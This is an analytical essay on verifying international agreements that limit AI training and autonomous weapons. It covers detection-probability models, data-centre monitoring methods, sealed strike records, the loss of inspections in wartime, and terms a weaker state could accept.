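The current pledges on military AI include no verification, and a cap on training would be of little use without it. Monitors would have to detect a breach before breakout time has passed, while the other side can still respond. They would also have to distinguish a breach that reflects government policy from one caused by a single company or a software fault. They would have to do both without helping a rival plan an attack.

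### How much detection is enough

Suppose a government gains G if it reaches breakout unnoticed. If its rival notices in time, it gains nothing and loses L through sanctions, retaliation or lost benefits. With a chance D of detection, cheating is worth (1 − D)G − DL on average, so it pays unless

D ≥ G / (G + L)

In peacetime, G might be 1 and L might be 3, so a 25% chance of detection is enough. If the government is losing a war that the breach could turn around, G might rise to 9, which raises the threshold to 9/12, or 75%.

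Suppose monitors have a 20% chance each month of noticing a breach that takes six months. The chance that they miss it in all six months is 0.8⁶, or 26%, so they have a 74% chance of catching it. That is about three times the detection rate needed in peace, but one percentage point below the rate needed in the war.

| Change | Chance of detection | Threshold for the losing side | Does the limit hold in war? |
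|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 75% | No, narrowly |
| Monthly detection rises from 20% to 25% | 82% | 75% | Yes |
| The breach takes seven months | 79% | 75% | Yes |
| L rises from 3 to 4 | 74% | 69% | Yes |
| L falls from 3 to 1 | 74% | 90% | No |
| The breach takes one month | 20% | 75% | No, and not in peace either |

Small improvements can save the limit when it is this close to holding. But if leaders are gambling for resurrection, L may be close to zero, and then no realistic monitoring would deter them. Faster detection and a longer breakout time would still help, because they give the rival a better chance of stopping the project.

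Monitors also raise false alarms. If a rival would wrongly punish a compliant government with probability f, that government loses fL on average even though it complies, and the threshold becomes (G + fL) / (G + L). With f at 10%, the threshold rises from 25% to 32.5% in peace and from 75% to 77.5% in war. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), suggests responding to ambiguous signs in steps to avoid punishing compliant governments. A rival could first ask for clarification, then investigate a particular site, then demand that it shut down temporarily. The paper also suggests that governments report breaches by their own companies, so that a government that stayed silent would look complicit.

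### Checking data centres

Most plans for verifying limits on advanced AI start with compute. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by its scientific advisers, gives the main reasons. The amount of computing that the most capable models need is huge and has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, and monitors can detect development on that scale. Models and algorithms take up far less space than computing hardware and are easier to move. Besides finding the chips, monitors need to know how their owners use them and what the resulting models can do, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of one plan explains.

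Baker and colleagues divide monitoring into four parts: checking that developers describe their work truthfully, that this work obeys the rule, that known data centres do nothing else, and that there are no secret ones. A government that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to get caught. If monitors would catch 90% of breaches at known data centres but only 30% at secret ones, the chance of detection is 30%, and better equipment at the known sites will not raise it.

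Aiming several methods at the same weak point can raise the chance of detection. If three methods each have a 40% chance of finding a secret data centre and they fail independently, all three miss it 22% of the time. At least one therefore finds it 78% of the time, slightly above the threshold for the losing side in the example.

The estimates in the table come from Baker and colleagues and from *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

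| Method | What it can find | What it cannot show | Readiness in mid-2025 | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Chips missing from their declared places | What the chips compute | Simple for new chips, harder for chips already sold | Where the compute is and how much there is |
| On-site inspection | Undeclared equipment, extra rooms, tampering | What the chips compute | Decades of practice at nuclear plants | Layout and security of the site |
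| Network monitoring | Data traffic that does not fit the declared work | Details outside the traffic it samples | Months to a few years | Little, if the analysis stays sealed |
| Power meters and repeated calculations | Large amounts of unexplained computing | Small amounts within the margin of error | Some technical problems unsolved | Little, if the analysis stays sealed |
| Security features on chips | Which code, data and model a chip used | Anything on chips without the features | Existing features may be too weak, and new ones take years | Little, unless the security fails |
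| Satellites and intelligence | Large building projects, some secret plans | The details of most computing | In use | Whatever the spies find |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects that staff know about | Breaches known only to a few loyal people | Could start quickly | Possibly trade secrets, unless the questions are narrow |

A chip register would record where advanced chips are from the factory to the scrapyard, and inspectors would check a random sample. It would be fairly cheap, but a rival considering sabotage could use it as a list of targets. Baker and colleagues think governments could accept this risk, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. But both had enough weapons to survive an attack on some of those bases, and a laggard with only a few large data centres may feel less secure.

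Inspectors could compare a data centre with its plans during construction and install sealed cameras, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear plants. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines each of the agency's tools to see what AI monitors could borrow. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI hardware away from advanced weapons and weapons factories now, so that inspectors could later visit the hardware without seeing the weapons or factories.

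Chips that train a model together constantly exchange data. Devices on the cables between them could record a random sample of this traffic, and a sealed computer could compare it with what the declared work should produce. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install simple off-chip devices in as little as several months. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the strongest version, which would record all traffic between individual chips, because manufacturers would have to redesign some of the surrounding hardware.

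Monitors could also audit the amount of computing. A trusted computer would repeat random pieces of the declared training to see whether the results matched, while meters recorded how much power the chips used. If the declared work accounted for only 70% of the computing estimated from the meter readings, the owner would have to explain the rest, though a small gap might be measurement error. Putting a meter on every chip would mean making and installing millions of devices, since forecasters expected Nvidia to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100 chips in 2024 alone. One meter per rack of chips would be cheaper but less precise.

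The most exact record would come from the chips themselves. Secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software, which could sign a certificate for each model the chip trains. Confidential computing, a related feature, lets two parties run an agreed test on each other's secret data and see only the result. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic. But rivals would find it hard to trust chips that the other side had designed or built, and such features have a mixed record. Intel counted 55 weaknesses found during 2024 in this kind of technology from Intel and its competitor AMD. If a treaty depended on the chips and they turned out to be insecure, replacing 4 million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

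Without a rival's permission, a government can use satellites and spies to track large construction projects and power supplies, and sometimes to obtain secret plans. But Harack and colleagues doubt that these methods could give it regular access to the details of what the rival's computers are doing.

Employees may notice breaches that sensors miss. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with work on its first Gemini models. A treaty could let inspectors interview such employees privately, with questions limited to compliance, and reward those who report a breach. This would cost little, but it depends on people being willing to risk their careers, or in some countries their freedom. Harack and colleagues would not rely on it alone to support an agreement. As AI takes over more of the work, fewer people will be in a position to report a breach.

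Harack and colleagues judged in mid-2025 that nobody could yet verify detailed rules on data-centre computing. They estimated that a crash programme could cover a few key data centres in about a year, and that wider coverage would take one to three years of intense work. Baker and colleagues also think reliable technical checks are possible, but only after researchers solve a list of open problems and then try hard to break the solutions. Very little money was going into this research. They mention grants of $4.1 million, about the price of 137 H100 chips, for one leading approach in 2024.

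### When autonomy is a software setting

A drone that selects its own targets needs only a small, cheap computer, so a register of data-centre chips would not find it. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) points out that a ban on all armed drones would be much easier to check, because inspectors could look for bomb bays and weapon mounts. But about 40 countries already own armed drones and will not give them up. A narrower rule requiring a person to order each attack would let them keep the aircraft, but inspectors could not tell from the bomb bays and weapon mounts whether a drone complied, because only its software would differ.

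Checking a weapon's software before an attack is close to hopeless. Armies would not show it to a rival. Even if they did, an inspector could confirm that a drone waited for human approval, and its owner could install a different version the next day. The inspector would have to prove that the weapon will never attack without human approval, whereas a check after an attack only has to prove that a person ordered that particular strike.

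In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed a way to do this. They wrote the paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of researchers who want to ban autonomous weapons.

Suppose an operator orders a strike at 10:02:14. The control console stores what the operator saw, the commands, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. A sealed device, whose design all parties know, computes a short code called a hash from this record and adds the time. Changing even one bit of the record would produce a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash. A second sealed device, on the weapon, records the weapon firing at 10:02:20 and stores the hash sent by the console.

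Inspectors from a treaty organisation later collect the hashes and times, while the army keeps the records. If someone questions the strike, the army hands over the record and the organisation recomputes its hash. A match shows that nobody has altered the record since the strike, and the times show that the order came before the shot.

In Altmann's 2024 version, the organisation would wait months after an attack before asking for records, so that they no longer helped the enemy, but probably not much more than a year. It would choose some attacks at random and others because they looked suspicious. Drones that destroy themselves on impact would first send their data to the console. Armies already record most of this information, so Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible. But nobody has fully developed the system, and he calls for a systematic study of how states might cheat.

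The record could also make the vague promise that a human will be "involved" easier to check. It would show how long the operator looked at each target and what information was on the screen, but not whether the operator thought about the decision. Gubrud and Altmann would also require the commander to judge the target without relying on a machine's assessment. This requirement would rule out much of what armed forces now use AI for, and most of them would probably refuse it.

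ICRAC's *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* argues that such records, perhaps with some random inspections, should be enough to deter states from using fully autonomous weapons. That is too optimistic for a losing side. A check months later cannot take back what the attack won, so the cheater keeps G and then risks L. Compliance pays only if

D × L ≥ G

If the gain from a breach (G) is 1 and the penalty (L) is 3, the chance of detection must be at least 33% to deter a breach that monitors detect too late to stop, compared with 25% when they can stop it in time. If G is 9, even certain detection is not enough, because the gain exceeds the penalty of 3. Sealed records might restrain an army in a border clash or an occupation, but they would do little to restrain one that thought autonomous drones could save it from defeat.

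Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, looks for evidence of autonomy that can be gathered without the attacker's cooperation. The drones' behaviour can suggest it, if they react faster than people can or if a swarm too large for any plausible number of pilots still adapts to events. Wreckage can be more revealing. A drone that cannot receive commands must have flown without a pilot, while one without a specialised AI chip probably could not choose its own targets. Investigators of the July 2026 strike in Zaporizhzhia relied on this kind of evidence. But military drones may be encrypted or too badly damaged to examine, and the victim usually holds the wreckage, so other governments may not trust its findings.

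Wreckage and sealed records would work better together. Suspicious wreckage would give the victim grounds for a complaint, and if the accused army had followed the rule, it could answer by producing the record of a human order. If it refused, outsiders would have reason to suspect a breach. The record might also show that an apparent breach was a malfunction, in which a person had ordered a strike on a legitimate target and the drone had failed.

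Harack and colleagues also consider hardware that would be harder to change than software. For example, a weapon's computer might have no connection to the firing mechanism, or too little computing power to act alone. But inspectors would have to examine the design closely, and an enemy could use what the inspectors learned to defeat the weapon. Limits on computing power would not stop drones as simple as those in Zaporizhzhia. The Oxford group rates agreements on AI weapons as barely verifiable now and expects only limited improvement after five years of serious work.

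### When inspectors leave

In wartime, a limit needs a higher chance of detection to survive, but monitors are less able to provide it. In both Iraq and Iran, inspectors lost access around the time the bombing began. Suppose their departure cuts the chance of noticing a breach from 20% a month to 5%. Monitors would then catch a six-month breach only 26% of the time. That is still enough in the peacetime example, but the limit needs 75% when one side is losing. At 5% a month, a breach would have to last more than two years for monitors to have a 75% chance of catching it.

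*Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts methods by whether they need the inspected state's permission, which is a good first guide to which ones would survive a war. Inspections and private meetings with employees would end, leaving satellites, intercepted messages, spies and captured weapons. The sealed devices that monitor a data centre might keep recording, but no outsider could check whether they were still intact.

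This change favours the stronger side, which usually has more satellites and better spies. A weak country that had relied on inspectors might lose nearly all its information about its enemy, while the enemy could still watch it from space. Baker and colleagues suggest that countries without good intelligence could rely on a stronger state with the same interest in catching a violator. A third country might trust the United States to watch China, for example, or China to watch the United States. But a country at war needs the stronger state to share secrets quickly, and that state might have its own reasons to exaggerate or stay silent.

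War would also make the expulsion of inspectors harder to interpret. In peacetime, expulsion strongly suggests cheating, and a treaty can treat it as a violation. During a war, a government that obeys every limit may still expel inspectors because it fears they will help the enemy choose targets.

Sealed records of attacks could survive better, because they were designed to be checked later. Harack and colleagues note that weapons could send hashes of the records to a neutral body throughout a war, in daily or weekly bundles that would not reveal how many weapons were operating. The army would disclose the records only when they had lost their military value. But an army in retreat might lose its records in the fighting, or destroy them and blame the fighting. The hashes would then prove that the records had existed but would not show what they contained.

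A better way to prepare for war may be to ensure, before inspectors leave, that any breach would be slow. One option is to arrange chips in small fixed groups, so that training a very large model takes much more time and money. Harack and colleagues cite an estimate from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) that this could make a forbidden training run about a hundred times as expensive. The arrangement would reveal almost nothing about what the chips were doing. If it stretched a six-month breach to five years, monitors with only a 5% chance of detecting the breach each month would catch it 95% of the time. The arrangement would have to be built into the hardware, because if a government could undo it in two months, it would add only two months to the breakout time.

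Some designs would go further and slow a chip down unless it regularly received permission to continue. This could enforce a limit even after inspectors had left, but a rival that controlled the permissions could switch off a country's AI at the start of a war. Requiring several parties to approve a shutdown would reduce that danger, but it would also let a friend of the violator block a shutdown.

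These monitoring methods do little to support rules on deploying weapons, because an army can switch on finished software within hours. In wartime, monitoring can mostly provide evidence for punishing violations of those rules later.

### Terms a weaker side could accept

Equal duties look fair, and a weaker side would probably reject anything less, but equal inspections would leave it less protected than the leader. Both sides could use the same sealed devices, built to a public design, and each could take apart a random sample to check for hidden functions. But the leader has more chips, so it could finish a secret training run sooner. In the earlier example, the leader took about five months and the laggard took two years. Monitors with a 20% chance of detecting the run each month would catch the laggard more than 99% of the time and the leader only 67% of the time.

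Inspectors would need about a 66% chance of detecting a violation each month to catch the leader as often as the laggard. The laggard could therefore reasonably ask for inspections in proportion to each side's chips. The leader might object that it was accepting more intrusion than its rival. It could also point out that it would be more certain of the laggard's compliance than the laggard would be of the leader's.

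Countries that fear attack care the most about who inspects them. Iran's objection to nuclear inspections would apply to data centres too. A neutral organisation would be easier to accept than a rival's officials, but Baker and colleagues warn that it might take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence services. They suggest a compromise in which a national inspection office hires citizens of third countries to conduct interviews.

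The most promising answer to the trade-off between transparency and security is a check that reveals only whether a country has complied. Harack and colleagues describe a neutral data centre that both rivals would build and guard together. While a developer trained a model, devices in its own data centre would produce hashes of the model, the code and the training data. The developer would later bring the originals to the neutral centre, which would use the hashes to confirm they were the same files. The rival would bring its own secret tests. Computers cut off from the outside would run these tests, and only a pass or fail result would leave the building.

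If this worked, a laggard could check a leader's model without stealing it, and a leader could check a laggard's military model without learning how it chose targets. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, detection would improve without giving the rival much better prospects in a war. Harack and colleagues admit that it is not yet clear whether anyone can build such a centre. A developer given only a "fail" would also want to know what had gone wrong. Human inspectors could investigate, but they would leave remembering any secrets they had seen.

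Another possible concession is to let the inspected side delay disclosing information until it is less useful to an enemy, although the other side wants it early. In the main example, a three-month delay would leave monitors only three months to notice a six-month breach, and their chance of catching it would fall from 74% to 49%. That is still well above the 25% needed in peace, so a government might accept the delay to get an agreement. However, the limit would be much less likely to survive a losing war.

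### The case that deployment cannot be verified

The US government's National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence concluded that arms control of AI-enabled weapons "is currently technically unverifiable" (quoted in Altmann), but the commission also recommended research into ways to verify such arms control.

The case against verification is stronger for deployment than for training. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips for months, but a finished model can run in many places on many kinds of equipment. Harack and colleagues, who are fairly optimistic about monitoring data centres, accept several of the sceptics' points about deployment. A small amount of use might be enough to design a biological weapon. The same answer from a model could be legal for a security researcher and criminal for a hacker, so monitors would need to know who asked and why. Checking deployment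 therefore exposes more private and military information than checking training does. Many ways of proving that a particular model gave an answer also take far longer than producing the answer.

They reply that monitors do not need to check everything. A data centre could store a hash of every exchange with a model, and monitors could then choose some exchanges at random and examine them in a sealed facility. The operator would not know in advance which ones. If 1% of exchanges broke the rule, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. The same sample would almost certainly miss a violation that occurred in only one exchange in a million.

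Sampling could therefore support a limit on mass deployment, such as a ban on running an untested model for millions of users or on using thousands of chips to direct a military campaign. It would not stop an isolated dangerous use. It also works only on hardware that monitors know about, and Baker and colleagues restrict their claims to large-scale computing. Better chips and algorithms would gradually weaken a limit on deployment, as they would a cap on training.

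The two sides of this dispute often have different rules in mind. The sceptics are right that nobody can prove in advance that a drone will wait for a person's approval, and probably right that small-scale use will escape monitoring. Their case is weaker if they claim that no AI deployment can be verified, because large data centres are physical places that need chips, power and staff. An article in Lawfare similarly argues that verifying AI agreements is possible but "not trivial".

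Some supporters of an autonomous weapons ban reply that states can agree to limits without verification and often have. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre, analysed 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found no oversight for 40% of the weapons they regulate. Gubrud and Altmann mention bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which states regularly respect although those agreements provide no way to check compliance. But a government gives up little by obeying these bans, because neither weapon is likely to decide a war. Autonomous drones might decide one, so a rival would have good reason to want verification.
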